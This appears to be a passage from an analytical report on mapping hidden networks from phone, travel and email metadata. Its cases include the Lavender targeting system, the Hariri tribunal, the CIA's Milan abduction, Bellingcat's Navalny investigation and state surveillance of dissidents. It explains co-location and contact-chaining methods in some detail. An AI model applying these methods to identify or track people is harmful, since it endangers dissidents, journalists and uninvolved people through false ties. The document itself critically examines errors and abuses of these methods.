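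At its peak, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that rate, one reviewer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, but would not have time to look for an alibi or find the original evidence for a tie.

The army reportedly approved wide use of the system after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were linked to the militant groups. If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no such link.

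Lavender's 10% error rate is not directly comparable with SKYNET's 0.008%, because Lavender's figure implies a precision of 90%, while SKYNET's is a false positive rate. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers and SKYNET caught half of them, its precision would be only about 10%. Lavender had the advantage of a much higher base rate, because Hamas had many thousands of fighters in a population of only about two million.

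The 10% figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One officer told +972 that the training data included civil defence workers employed by the Hamas government. If the people who checked the sample used a similarly loose definition, they would have counted some of the system's mistakes as correct.

The Israeli army rejected the central claim, saying in a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its information systems were tools to help analysts. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. The dispute is therefore largely about how the army used Lavender, and whether an officer who approved a name after 20 seconds had really identified the target.

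According to +972 Magazine, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, argued in a 2021 book for a machine that could rapidly process large amounts of data to generate thousands of potential targets. The book makes the officers' description of Lavender's design more credible, but it does not confirm their claims about the error rate or the length of the reviews.

Yuval Abraham, who wrote the investigation, told Democracy Now! that a second system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the army could strike when they were at home with their families. If that account is right, a strike could kill many people whom nobody had accused of anything, even when the target was correctly identified.

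Later reporting has mostly covered other uses of the same surveillance. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. That September, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services after reports that it was storing recordings of Palestinians' calls on the company's servers. Both cases involve the content of conversations as well as metadata. Nobody appears to have published an independent check of Lavender's list against the people who were on it.

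## Criminal cases and press investigations that exposed hidden networks

A prosecutor who relies on a network map has to name the people on it in public, and their lawyers can challenge every tie. This happened on a very large scale in the prosecution over the killing of Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon. On February 14, 2005, a suicide bomber blew up Hariri's convoy in Beirut with a truck carrying more than two tonnes of explosives. The bomb killed Hariri and 21 other people and injured at least 226, according to the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Appeal Judgment* (2022).

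The UN Security Council created the Special Tribunal for Lebanon in 2007 to try the Hariri assassination case. According to Traldi (2020), in *Special Tribunal for Lebanon Hands Down Historic Verdict on Hariri Assassination Charges*, the prosecutors' direct evidence supported only one element of the case against one of the accused, and the judges found it unreliable. Most of the other evidence was communications metadata.

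### Phones that called only each other

Wissam Eid, a Lebanese intelligence officer, did the original analysis of the phone records. He died in a car bombing shortly after sharing it with the United Nations. The961, a Lebanese website, reports that he began by collecting records from the country's two mobile companies, and that the first group of phones he found was what investigators later called the Red network.

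The records ran to billions of entries. According to Leiden Guidelines' *E. Call Data Records*, which covers evidence in international courts, the judges declined to admit them in raw form because they were unreadable strings of numbers and symbols. The judges did admit call sequence tables, which list one phone's calls in order, with the cell sector at the start and end of each. (A cell sector is the area that one antenna on a phone mast covers.)

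The Red phones called only each other, whereas most people eventually phone a relative, a garage or a bank. The Jerusalem Post's *Hariri indictment says phones link suspects to killing* reports the prosecution's claim that this network operated from January 4, 2005, until two minutes before the explosion. The locations of the Red phones and a second, Blue network showed surveillance of Hariri on at least 15 days.

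The bombing gave investigators a starting point. They could look for phones that had been near Hariri day after day and went silent around the time of the attack, rather than decide which of Lebanon's phones looked suspicious in general. Very few phones belonging to uninvolved people would fit that pattern.

According to the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's (2017) summary, the indictment described four closed phone networks (Red, Green, Blue and Yellow) and three Purple phones. A press account quoted by Schneier says the Green network consisted of 18 phones bought with false identification. Someone paid all 18 bills in cash every month from September 2004 to May 2005. The total came to $7,375, although 15 of the phones were hardly used.

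The false identification was weaker evidence than it might seem. A man who had sold SIM cards told the tribunal that the name on the form very rarely matched the buyer's, and that he made up names, addresses and signatures himself. Almost any prepaid line in Lebanon would therefore have looked anonymous. The Lebanese authorities had charged him over the forms for eight Red SIM cards and jailed him for almost three years without a trial.

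### Tying a phone to a person

A closed network is easy to notice, but its users are hard to identify. Contact chaining from a Red phone leads only to other Red phones, never to a mother or an employer who could help identify the user. Investigators used location data instead. If a covert phone and an ordinary one are repeatedly in the same places at about the same times, and are never far apart at the same moment, one person may be carrying both. Investigators can then use the ordinary phone's calls to identify that person.

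The strength of this method, called co-location, depends on the number of matches. If a country has a million phones and one in 50 is near the covert phone at any given moment, a single match leaves 20,000 candidates. Three matches leave eight, and a fourth would probably leave only the right one. This assumes the matches are independent, which is not true of neighbours who commute together or accomplices who work as a team.

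Defence lawyers attacked the method on these grounds. CLDH (2017) reports that the defence lawyer Chad Mair put it to the prosecution's expert, Philips, that Philips had earlier said one example of possible co-location was not enough. Philips replied that he would expect few matches if the users had tried to keep their networks separate. That may be true, but two different users would also produce few matches, so finding few is not evidence of a single user.

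### What the judges accepted and rejected

In August 2020 the trial judges convicted Salim Ayyash of conspiracy, a terrorist act, murder and attempted murder. They accepted that the users of the Red phones had tracked Hariri and prepared the attack, and that Ayyash had used one of the phones, Red 741. *The Prosecutor v. Salim Jamil Ayyash, Hassan Habib Merhi, Hussein Hassan Oneissi*, the International Crimes Database's digest of the judgment, states that without that phone there would have been no evidence linking him to the bombing. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that co-location tied Ayyash to the Red network and that nobody identified its five other users.

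The judges acquitted Hassan Merhi, Hussein Oneissi and Assad Sabra, whom the prosecution accused of organising a cover-up. Soon after the explosion, callers had told Al Jazeera and Reuters about a video left in a tree. In it, a young man named Ahmad Abu Adass claimed responsibility for the attack on behalf of an Islamist group. The group was fictitious, and Abu Adass was not the bomber. The prosecution alleged that Merhi had supervised the false claim and that Oneissi and Sabra had carried it out using Purple phones.

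The judges acquitted Oneissi and Sabra because using mobiles, calling each other and being in the right area did not prove that the two men knew about the attack and accepted it. They acquitted Merhi because they found too little evidence of what he had done.

The judges also refused to infer who had been in command. The prosecution argued that Mustafa Badreddine, who died in 2016, had led the plot, relying partly on calls from the Green network to people who then used other networks. The judges were not satisfied that he had masterminded it. They found that Syria and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had motives, but saw no evidence that Hezbollah's leadership was involved and no direct evidence against Syria.

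In March 2022 the appeals judges reached different conclusions from the same evidence and convicted Merhi and Oneissi.

| Accused | Alleged role | Trial, 2020 | Appeal, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyash | Surveillance and killing | Guilty | Not reviewed |
| Merhi | Supervised the false claim | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Oneissi | Helped prepare and spread it | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Sabra | Helped prepare and spread it | Not guilty | Prosecution did not appeal |
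| Badreddine | Head of the plot | Case ended at his death | Named as a member of the command network |

The appeals judges objected mainly to how the trial judges had read the phone data. They did not think the trial judges had set the wrong standard for circumstantial evidence. In their view, the trial judges had miscounted how often a Green phone used a particular cell sector, and should have found on the evidence as a whole that Merhi was its user. The trial judges had also relied on an estimate that the coverage maps were 60% to 70% accurate, and so drew too large an area in which Oneissi could have been after the attack. They had also worried too much about congestion, in which an overloaded mast can pass a call to a neighbouring cell and make the phone appear to be somewhere else.

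With those corrections, the appeals judges thought that the Purple phones' movements, and the fact that their users discarded them at the same time, proved the cover-up beyond reasonable doubt. They also described the Green network as a covert Hezbollah network that had acted as mission command. That finding also relied on evidence other than metadata, including evidence from the witness Wissam Al-Hassan that the defence had not been able to test.

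The appeals judges also corrected a legal error. The trial judges had required proof that the conspirators knew Hariri was the target, and the appeals judges held that this was unnecessary. The reversal was therefore partly about the law, but it still gives reason for caution about the precision of phone evidence. The two panels had years to study the same calls, and they disagreed about who used one phone and how closely a mast could locate another.

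None of the accused ever appeared in court. They had defence lawyers, but the tribunal did not let Ayyash's lawyers appeal because he was absent. As a result, no appeal court reviewed the conviction that rested on Red 741. According to UN Geneva (2023), the tribunal heard from 297 witnesses and published a 2,641-page judgment, and the three convicted men were still at large when it closed in 2023.

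### The CIA in Milan

Phone records also exposed a government operation. On February 17, 2003, a group of men and women stopped Osama Hassan Nasr, an imam known as Abu Omar, on his way to a mosque in Milan and pushed him into a minivan. Two weeks later, according to Italian court documents described by the Center for Public Integrity, an American diplomat told the Italian authorities that Nasr had disappeared in the Balkans. Nasr was in Egypt, where he says his jailers tortured him.

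Italian police examined phone traffic from the time of the abduction. In testimony reported by NBC News' *Cop*, an officer, Megale, said 11 users were in strong contact and their calls became more intense as the abduction approached. Further analysis raised the count to 17 phones, with one group near the scene and another near the motorway. The count later reached 33, including the phones of an advance team.

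Most of the calls converged on one phone, whose user the court papers call "X", according to the Mail & Guardian. Investigators concluded that X led the operation but never identified X. The last trace of this phone is a call to Virginia, where the CIA has its headquarters, on the day of the abduction. The phone of the operation's coordinator became active again in Egypt on March 3, the same day as the diplomat's message about the Balkans.

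Records of flights, hire cars and hotels supported the map. Daily News Egypt's *Proof of CIA kidnapping 'indisputable': Italian prosecutor* describes how prosecutor Armando Spataro used them against 26 Americans in his closing argument. These records were valuable because they came from different companies and could have contradicted the phone data. The Los Angeles Times' *Italy Orders Arrest of 13 CIA Operatives*, which reports the first arrest warrants, also mentions witnesses to the abduction. In November 2009 the court convicted 23 of the Americans, all in their absence.

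The same method could have implicated someone without good evidence. According to an Italian newspaper article translated by Watching America, a handset that one of the abductors had used came back into service a year and a half later with a different SIM card. The police recognised it by its IMEI, the serial number built into the handset. Its new user worked for the American diplomatic service in Rome. This was a useful clue that the phone belonged to the US government, but not evidence that the new user had taken part in the abduction. Software that merged both SIM cards into one node would have placed that person at the scene.

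### The officers who followed Navalny

In August 2020 a nerve agent nearly killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. That December, the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners The Insider, Der Spiegel and CNN identified a team of officers from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who had followed him. Bellingcat's *Hunting the Hunters* (2020) explains the method.

The investigators first looked at call metadata for two executives of a company that Bellingcat had linked to nerve agents. They checked for a surge of calls to an institute connected with military intelligence, which Bellingcat had blamed for earlier poisonings, but found only one. Calls with the FSB had surged instead. On July 6, four FSB employees phoned the company's chief executive.

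The investigators then searched passenger lists, guessing that agents would avoid Navalny's own flights but travel at about the same time. They looked for people who had flown from Moscow to Novosibirsk on the same day as Navalny or the day before, and who also held tickets from Tomsk to Moscow for August 20 or 21. This led them to an Aleksey Frolov, who had no taxpayer number, car or registered address. Frolov never boarded the flight home, which fits the emergency diversion of Navalny's plane to Omsk.

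Two other men were on Frolov's booking. One of them, Vladimir Panyaev, used his real name, and somebody had saved his number in their phone as "FSB". His earlier trips, going back to 2017, matched places Navalny had visited or planned to visit.

Panyaev had once flown with an Aleksey Alexandrov, who was born exactly a year after Frolov's stated date of birth and whose wife's maiden name was Frolova. Alexandrov had not booked any travel that August, but his phone connected to a mast near Navalny's hotel in Novosibirsk on August 14 and was near Navalny's hotel in Tomsk on August 20. The investigators concluded that Frolov was Alexandrov's cover name. Their reasoning resembles the tribunal's use of co-location, except that they compared the phone's locations with a plane ticket rather than with a second phone's locations.

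Bellingcat and its partners used Alexandrov's calls to identify his colleagues. Meduza's *‘Bellingcat’ joint investigation implicates FSB in Navalny poisoning* (2020) gives their count as at least 15 operatives, at least eight of whom had been in close contact during the operations.

The match on one itinerary was only a lead, because an innocent business traveller could have fitted the same pattern. Bellingcat does not say how many other passengers did. Repeated trips over more than three years, a false identity and calls to FSB scientists are much harder to explain innocently. They are evidence that these men followed Navalny, but Daily Sabah points out that the article does not establish any direct contact between him and the named agents.

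Bellingcat argued that the Russian state now had to provide an innocent explanation. The Kremlin declined to comment and the FSB did not reply. A week later, Navalny released better evidence of the men's purpose, a recording of a phone call. In it, Konstantin Kudryavtsev, one of the men on Bellingcat's map, described cleaning Navalny's clothes after the poisoning, apparently believing he was talking to an official's aide. The FSB called the recording a fake.

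### Is it right to buy leaked records?

Bellingcat got much of its data from leaks and from Russia's black market. A Telegram bot supplied an officer's passport number, car and usual parking places for about 10 euros. A BBC journalist who tested the market paid about 110 euros for phone records of himself and a relative, which included their near-exact locations. Low-level employees of phone companies, banks and the police often fetch the data, and some face criminal charges for it.

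The objection to buying such records is that the journalist pays someone to break the law and supports a market that harms everyone in the database. The passengers who shared a flight with Frolov had done nothing to justify a search. The same sellers would also supply a buyer who wanted to find a dissident or a former wife. Bellingcat itself concedes that the privacy implications are "obvious and terrifying".

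Bellingcat replies that Russia's petty corruption can also be turned against the security services. Axios' *Investigation identifies Russian officers who tailed Navalny before poisoning* (2020) quotes the group as noting that no country except Russia, the suspect, had offered its jurisdiction for an official investigation. The group says it checks every source against others, including databases that leaked years before the events and that the government can no longer alter. In Meduza's *It's always a choice* (2020), Bellingcat's lead investigator, Christo Grozev, described the group's approach to the evidence as "conservative".

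Cross-checking addresses the concern about errors but not the one about privacy. The necessity argument is more persuasive, at least in this case, because the attempted murder was serious and the police answered to the suspect. The same argument would not justify buying a minister's phone records to look for an affair. It also relies on journalists' restraint, which nobody outside the newsroom can enforce.

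The Hariri tribunal faced a similar complaint about the transfer of call records, but it had safeguards that journalists lack. Its judges found a legal basis for the transfer. They also noted that the case could not have been built without the records, and that only people with a duty of confidentiality had access to them.

Such data may also become harder to get. In Deutsche Welle's *Bellingcat on Navalny*, Grozev said it had been easy to get until recently, but he was not sure it would remain so after publication.

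### The Epstein emails

The largest recent attempt to map a powerful man's contacts began with the release of documents about Jeffrey Epstein, who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. A congressional committee published a batch of his emails in late 2025, and the US Department of Justice released more than three million pages of files on January 30, 2026.

Volunteers made the material easier to use. Jmail presented the emails as a working inbox with a list of correspondents, and the Epstein Document Network Explorer used language models to extract relationships between people, places and events. In February 2026 The Economist worked with the Jmail team to analyse about 1.4 million emails.

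A quarter of Epstein's top contacts outside his staff had Wikipedia pages, and they included at least 18 current or former billionaires, according to a summary by FlowingData. Most of the email was with staff and business partners, so a simple count would rank them as the most important people in his life. Most exchanges were balanced, but Epstein sent Bill Gates many messages and received few replies. The two also met on a number of occasions, so the low number of replies is not a measure of their relationship.

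The counts therefore show whom Epstein cultivated and who answered. Contact with him is not evidence of wrongdoing, or even of knowing about his crimes. Fortune (2025) reported that the first batch of emails did not implicate his correspondents in those crimes. The Economist had a language model read the messages and score them on an "alarm index" to find disturbing threads. Its article *The Epstein files tell a story of justice denied* (2026) reports that about 1,500 threads fell into the most severe category. The score depends on the messages' content and, like any flag, is only a reason to read the thread.

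Fowler and Diaz (2026), in *Powerful people, random redactions*, report for NPR that the files contain countless duplicates of the same email threads, with different parts blacked out. Counting each copy would make some ties look stronger than they are, and a name hidden in one copy may appear in another. The text also comes from scans, and a misread address can attach a message to the wrong person. Tax Policy Associates' *Epstein files* (2026), a search tool for about 7,500 documents related to the British politician Peter Mandelson, returns the original pages because machine-read text can be "unreliable/incomplete".

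A notice on the network explorer, reproduced by beSpacific, warns that it is "likely that there are some errors and omissions" in the relationships that language models extracted, and advises users to check the source documents. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for these relationships or for the name matching. In the web-research test described earlier, 2.4% of relationships were faulty, but the rate may be higher for messy scans full of nicknames and half-sentences.

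The best-documented harm was to victims. Fowler and Diaz found numerous documents in which the Justice Department had failed to black out the names of abused women, including some whose names had never been public. Some files showed women's faces but hid men's. The department said that 0.1% of pages had exposed identifying information, which would be more than 3,000 pages. Victims' lawyers asked a judge to shut the website until the department had removed all of this information. The government caused these failures, not the volunteers' software, but a searchable copy made before the department corrected a file could keep a victim's name in circulation.

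Harm to people who were merely named is harder to assess. Fortune describes the case as a magnet for conspiracy theorists and online sleuths, so a false or trivial tie could easily expose someone to abuse. No one seems to have counted the people whom the tools matched wrongly or whom strangers harassed because their names appeared.

### Why some investigations succeeded

| Case | Known event | Evidence beyond phone or email records | Chance to answer |
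|---|---|---|---|
| Hariri | Bombing | Target's movements, the false claim, witnesses | Trial, with the accused absent |
| Abu Omar | Abduction | Flights, hotels, hire cars, witnesses | Trial, with the accused absent |
| Navalny | Poisoning | Flights, car registrations, older leaks | Requests for comment |
| Epstein emails | None for most contacts | Text of the messages | No formal process |

In the three successful investigations, investigators used a known event to decide which hours and places to examine. This narrowed the search to a small population likely to contain the people they sought, which makes precision high. Epstein's crimes were known too, but most of his correspondence had no particular connection to them. An email exchange with him could reflect complicity, a donation or a request for an introduction.

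Other evidence mattered most for establishing a network's purpose. Phone records showed that people in Milan had acted together, but a film crew might also make more and more calls around one street before a busy day. Evidence of the abduction and the flights ruled out an innocent explanation of that kind. In Beirut, where there was less evidence beyond the calls, the judges could name only one of the Red network's users and disagreed about the rest of the accused.

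The chance to answer protected the accused, and defence questions about co-location, coverage maps and SIM registration also exposed weaknesses that the prosecution had little reason to disclose. Press investigations have no equivalent to this questioning, though journalists can publish their method in enough detail for others to check.

Like the British agencies' case studies, these successes do not show how often the method fails. Newspapers rarely publish stories about networks that turned out not to exist, and prosecutors with a weak map usually drop the case. If investigators tried a technique 20 times and published only the three results that held up, readers would see a perfect record, although the true success rate was 15%. Even the Hariri inquiry had an early failure, which drew far less attention than the phone networks. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon (2020) records that the Lebanese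 authorities arrested eight people in 2005 and held them for long periods without charge, including four generals who were detained until April 2009.

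## Reports of use against dissidents, journalists and protesters

Lawyers for the men accused of killing Rafik Hariri could question the phone evidence, but a dissident may learn of such evidence only from an interrogator or a text message. Public knowledge of these cases is therefore patchy. Court records and official statements are the strongest evidence of misuse, followed by leaked police files. A vendor's leaked files show what a product can do, but often not whom a customer used it on. AI companies can see what a banned user asked for, but usually not whether the user built it. Victims can describe an interrogation but often have to guess how the police found them. Advertised functions are the weakest evidence, because vendors exaggerate.

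| Case | Records | Best evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP journalists, US | Phone logs | Official statement, guilty plea | The logs helped identify a source |
| Xinjiang, China | Calls, kinship, travel | Leaked police files | Officials detained people over lawful contacts |
| Russia | Messenger traffic, phone locations | Leaked vendor files, anonymous accounts | The tools exist, and contact can lead to arrest |
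| Iran | Phone locations | Testimony, an anonymous official | Interrogators used phone data |
| Uyghur travellers | Bookings, police records | AI company's report | A user wanted a monitoring tool |
| Belarus, Myanmar | Internet traffic | Laws and equipment | Capability only |

### Finding a journalist's source

Call records are well suited to a leak investigation. Investigators can start with the reporter's phone, use the publication date to choose which weeks to search, and look for contact with the limited number of officials who knew the secret.

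In May 2012 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the CIA had foiled a bomb plot in Yemen. The US Justice Department interviewed more than 550 people about the leak, then secretly obtained about two months of records for more than 20 of AP's phone lines. The department later said investigators identified Donald Sachtleben, a former FBI bomb technician, as a suspect only after comparing the reporter's phone records with other evidence. Sachtleben pleaded guilty.

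The inference was correct, but the department had taken records of offices where more than 100 journalists worked, and their other sources had nothing to do with the leak. Attorney General Eric Holder said the leak had put Americans at risk. AP's president, Gary Pruitt, said longtime sources had become reluctant to talk, even about subjects unrelated to national security.

London's Metropolitan Police disclosed in 2014 that it had obtained phone records of the Sun newspaper's political editor without a judge's approval. It was trying to identify the officers who had told the paper about a minister's argument with police at Downing Street. A tribunal ruled in 2015 that the law at the time gave journalists' sources too little protection. In the United States, the Justice Department largely stopped seizing journalists' records in 2021, but Attorney General Pam Bondi restored the power to do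 so in April 2025.

### Detained for a phone call

Authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, have treated people's ties to others as grounds for detention in themselves. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines phone records with data from banks, railways and other sources, and flags people for officials to question. The authorities sent around a million people to camps and prisons in a campaign that began in late 2016.

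The best evidence of how the platform chose people is a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture. Human Rights Watch (2020) found that IJOP had flagged most of them for their relationships or communications, or for being related to, travelling with or staying with someone the authorities considered suspicious. One detainee, whom the organisation calls Ms. T., had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the spreadsheet records their length to the second. The stated reason for detaining her was "links to sensitive countries".

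Researchers called the foreign number, and Ms. T's sister answered. The sister said police had asked Ms. T about her around the date of the detention, and Ms. T was now working in a factory, apparently against her will. The call records were accurate but showed only that the sisters had spoken to each other.

The authorities cited terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 200 of the detentions but accused none of these people of violence. About four in five were merely related to someone who had downloaded or shared forbidden material, or to someone already detained on such grounds. The authorities accused the remaining 40 or so people, 2% of the list, of downloading or sharing such material themselves.

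Trying to avoid surveillance also counted as suspicious. People on the list had repeatedly switched off their phones or used a number registered to someone else. According to Human Rights Watch, IJOP's mobile app prompted officers to investigate the relatives of anyone who had obtained a new phone number.

The spreadsheet is probably genuine, since Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as immediate family members and the sister's number worked. But it covers only one area and usually gives at most a sentence or two of reasons for each person. A separate police database from Xinjiang, which The Intercept (2021) obtained, contains millions of text messages, as well as call records and contact lists.

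The software had a commercial origin. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) cites leaked emails in which a manager at the Chinese company Landasoft wrote that its platform was "developed based on i2". IBM had bought i2, a program for analysing links in police data, in 2011. *America brought 'predictive policing' to China* (Papers, Please!, 2025) reproduces diagrams of the Chinese copy and of the IBM version, which maps relationships between mobile phone users. IBM said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and had no record of any sale of i2 to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau.

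The Xinjiang government told AP that it uses surveillance to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity" and does not target any ethnic group. Neither claim fits the leaked list well, because every detainee on it appears to be Uyghur and most of the recorded behaviour was lawful.

### Who messages whom in Russia

Even when a message is encrypted, the phone company can see when the data moves. If one phone repeatedly sends a file through a messenger and another phone receives a file of the same size a second later, the two users are probably in contact. Voice calls can be easier to trace because messengers often connect the two phones directly.

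A Russian company, MFI Soft, sells a tool called NetBeholder that analyses traffic from messaging apps. Krolik, Mozur and Satariano (2023) describe it from leaked company files in *Cracking Down on Dissent, Russia Seeds a Surveillance Supply Chain*. It can't read encrypted messages, but according to Balachuk (2023), in *Programs for tracking users of online messengers*, it can show the FSB who is talking to whom, when and where, and whether they have attached a file.

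NetBeholder can also compare two phones' movements over a day to look for a possible meeting. If several phones are often in the same area, it infers that one person may be carrying them all. This is the co-location method used in the Hariri case, with the same weaknesses.

The files are good evidence of what MFI Soft built, but the evidence that the authorities act on such data comes from anonymous people familiar with the process. They told Krolik and colleagues that a digital exchange with a suspicious person can lead to a deeper investigation or even arrest. The article gives no error rate. The reporters also note that Russia's older interception system, SORM, often worked badly because phone companies installed it incompletely and the volume of data could be overwhelming. VAS Experts, another supplier, said FSB officers use its products to fight terrorism.

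Russia has since tried to move people away from foreign messengers. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) describes how the authorities restricted WhatsApp and Telegram, at first saying this would fight phone fraud, and promoted a state-backed messenger called Max. Phone companies and a growing number of other services must store metadata and content for years and give them to the FSB on demand. A technical analysis found that the Android version of Max looked up users' real IP addresses and reported whether they were using a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Max said it needed the address for voice calls, but Mediazona rejects this explanation.

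Some government officials have reportedly bought a second phone just for the Max app. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) expects reporters and their sources to do the same. Russian authorities deny that Max is a surveillance tool. A separate phone keeps the app away from the owner's other files, but it offers less protection against tools like NetBeholder, which could link the two phones if the owner carried them together.

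According to an analysis reported by Meduza (2025), Telegram messages begin with an unencrypted device identifier that a company carrying the traffic could use to follow a device from one network to another. The analysis is evidence that this tracking is possible, but it does not identify anyone whom the FSB tracked this way.

### Phones near a protest

When protests began in Iran in late December 2025, some people received a text from the authorities about their "presence at illegal gatherings". The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026) reported that researchers concluded the government had most likely found them through their phones' locations. Filterwatch (2022) reported that similar texts had reached people who were merely nearby during earlier protests.

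Iranians and a government security official said that after the texts, the authorities questioned suspected protesters for hours on the basis of facial recognition and phone data. The official said the aim was to arrest the "leaders of the riots". Human Rights Watch (2026) cites reports of tens of thousands of arrests since December 28, but that figure does not show how many began with phone data.

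Citizen Lab's *You Move, They Follow* (2023) examined leaked plans for an Iranian system, SIAM, that could produce such lists. One command returns the number and handset identifier of every phone connected to a given phone mast's cell. Another returns a person's call history, including the other party's number, the length of each call and the caller's location. Iranians have to register their SIM cards, so the authorities can turn a list of phones into a list of names. The plans contained no procedure for checking a warrant. Citizen Lab could not tell how much of the system was in operation.

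With these two commands, an officer could list the phones in a square during a protest, collect their call records and look for a number that many of them had called. That number might belong to an organiser or to a taxi company. Repeating the search on several evenings would remove most passers-by, but people who live on the square would appear every time. Iranians told reporters that facial recognition and location data had wrongly identified people.

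The evidence from Belarus and Myanmar concerns laws and equipment. Recorded Future's *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape* reports that Belarus has used a version of SORM since 2010. Myanmar's 2025 cybersecurity law requires online services to keep users' IP addresses and browsing logs for three years and to hand them over on request. Its military government also reportedly uses Chinese equipment to inspect internet traffic. These powers would make it easier to map a protest movement, but this evidence does not show that either government has done so.

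### The United States since 2025

President Donald Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 on September 25, 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In The White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), he justified it by citing a dramatic increase in assassinations and other political violence. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces coordinate a strategy to investigate, prosecute and disrupt people and groups engaged in political violence and intimidation.

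The memorandum also covers funders. *NSPM-7* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, quotes the memorandum's instruction to "disrupt financial networks that fund domestic terrorism and political violence", an effort that involves the Treasury and the tax service. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie (2025), expects scrutiny of donors and of nonprofits engaged in advocacy, education or politically sensitive work. According to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*, the attorney general can recommend that the government designate a group a "domestic terrorist organization" and must send the White House a list of such groups.

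Tracing payments has the same problem with hubs as tracing calls. Suppose a foundation gives money to 300 groups, and a member of one of them sets fire to a building. The foundation is two hops from the arsonist, and the other 299 groups are three hops away. A map of these links would look the same whether the foundation had paid for the arson or for a food bank that the arsonist happened to join.

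Critics have documented prosecutions during the memorandum's first year. In *Enemies of the State*, a report for the advocacy group Free Press, Jindia and Benavidez (2026) write that the Department of Homeland Security surveilled and investigated people for protesting, handing out leaflets and texting about where immigration officers were. They say the memorandum creates no new powers but encourages agencies to combine the ones they have. Techdirt's *Trump Admin’s Campaign Against ‘Radical Left Terrorism’* (2026) calls it the legal engine behind a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters. Talking Points Memo's *Civil Liberties Groups From Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump’s NSPM-7* (2026) reports that the memorandum also has opponents outside the left.

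These accounts suggest why call records could matter, though they do not establish that agencies chose the defendants by analysing them. Jindia and Benavidez say prosecutors rely on conspiracy charges and treat texts among friends as evidence. In a conspiracy case, prosecutors must show that people agreed to act together, so a list of who was in a group chat can become evidence even against someone who wrote nothing in it.

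Immigration officers use Palantir's software to track and round up immigrants, according to The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026). The news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had also bought access to Webloc, which shows the phones present in a chosen area and where they go afterwards. ICE's stated purpose is to enforce immigration law. The Webloc purchase shows that ICE could follow people home from a protest, but not that it has done so.

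Police monitoring of protest is better documented, but it often involves social media posts instead of metadata. For *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a bulletin from an intelligence centre inside Philadelphia's police department. The centre had collected posts against AI data centres, including a Facebook meme and references to the novel *Dune*. It treated "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning disruptive but constitutionally protected protest or speech, as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. Its stated aim was to protect infrastructure, but it admitted that it had no specific information about planned attacks in the area.

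### Exiles and commercial AI models

Exiles are vulnerable to this kind of analysis because many of their ties lead back to people the government can question. The call that led to Ms. T's detention came from abroad. According to The Intercept, the Xinjiang police database also showed that officials flagged former residents as terrorists after they applied for political asylum in other countries. Even if an exiled journalist refuses to install Max, relatives in Russia may have it, and the Atlantic Council's digital research lab warns that contacts' accounts can expose people abroad.

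AI could help a government map a whole exile community. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes how software could combine data on social media, communication patterns and payments, then predict where people would gather. The paper presents this as an illustration of what the tools can do and acknowledges that it mixes real examples with hypothetical ones. *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) likewise discusses tools that "have been, or could be, deployed" and notes that abuses are hard to document.

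AI companies' reports offer some evidence of intent. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to edit and debug code for a tool that monitored social media for calls to protest against China in Western countries. The users said they were sending their findings to Chinese authorities. That October, OpenAI reported banning an account, apparently linked to a Chinese government entity, whose user wanted help planning a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would have compared transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs.

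The travel tool is closer to network inference because it would have used records of movement instead of posts. OpenAI saw the request but could not confirm that anyone built the system. Its reports cover only its own service, so a government that ran a downloadable model on its own computers would not appear in them.

### Why mistakes need not deter a repressive government

When a police force that answers to courts makes mistakes, it wastes investigators' time, loses cases and may owe compensation. A repressive government avoids many of these consequences and may also benefit when an innocent person's arrest frightens others.

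Let p be a list's precision, B the value a government places on detaining a real organiser, C the cost of detaining someone uninvolved, and F the value of the fear which that detention spreads. Its average gain per detention is:

gain = p × B + (1 − p) × (F − C)

As long as C is greater than F, the government gains on average only if precision exceeds this minimum:

minimum precision = (C − F) / (B + C − F)

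Suppose B is 100 and C is 10. If fear is worth nothing to the government, precision has to exceed 9%. If fear is worth 8, the minimum falls to 2%. Once fear is worth more than 10, the government gains from every detention and has no reason to care about precision.

Officials in Xinjiang could detain people easily because they did so without a trial or access to a lawyer. IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week in 2017, and the authorities detained most of them. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, told Kang that officials would rather "grab thousands of innocents" than miss one criminal. Superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie". Former officials also described arrest quotas, which rewarded officers for the number of people they detained, regardless of whether they were a threat.

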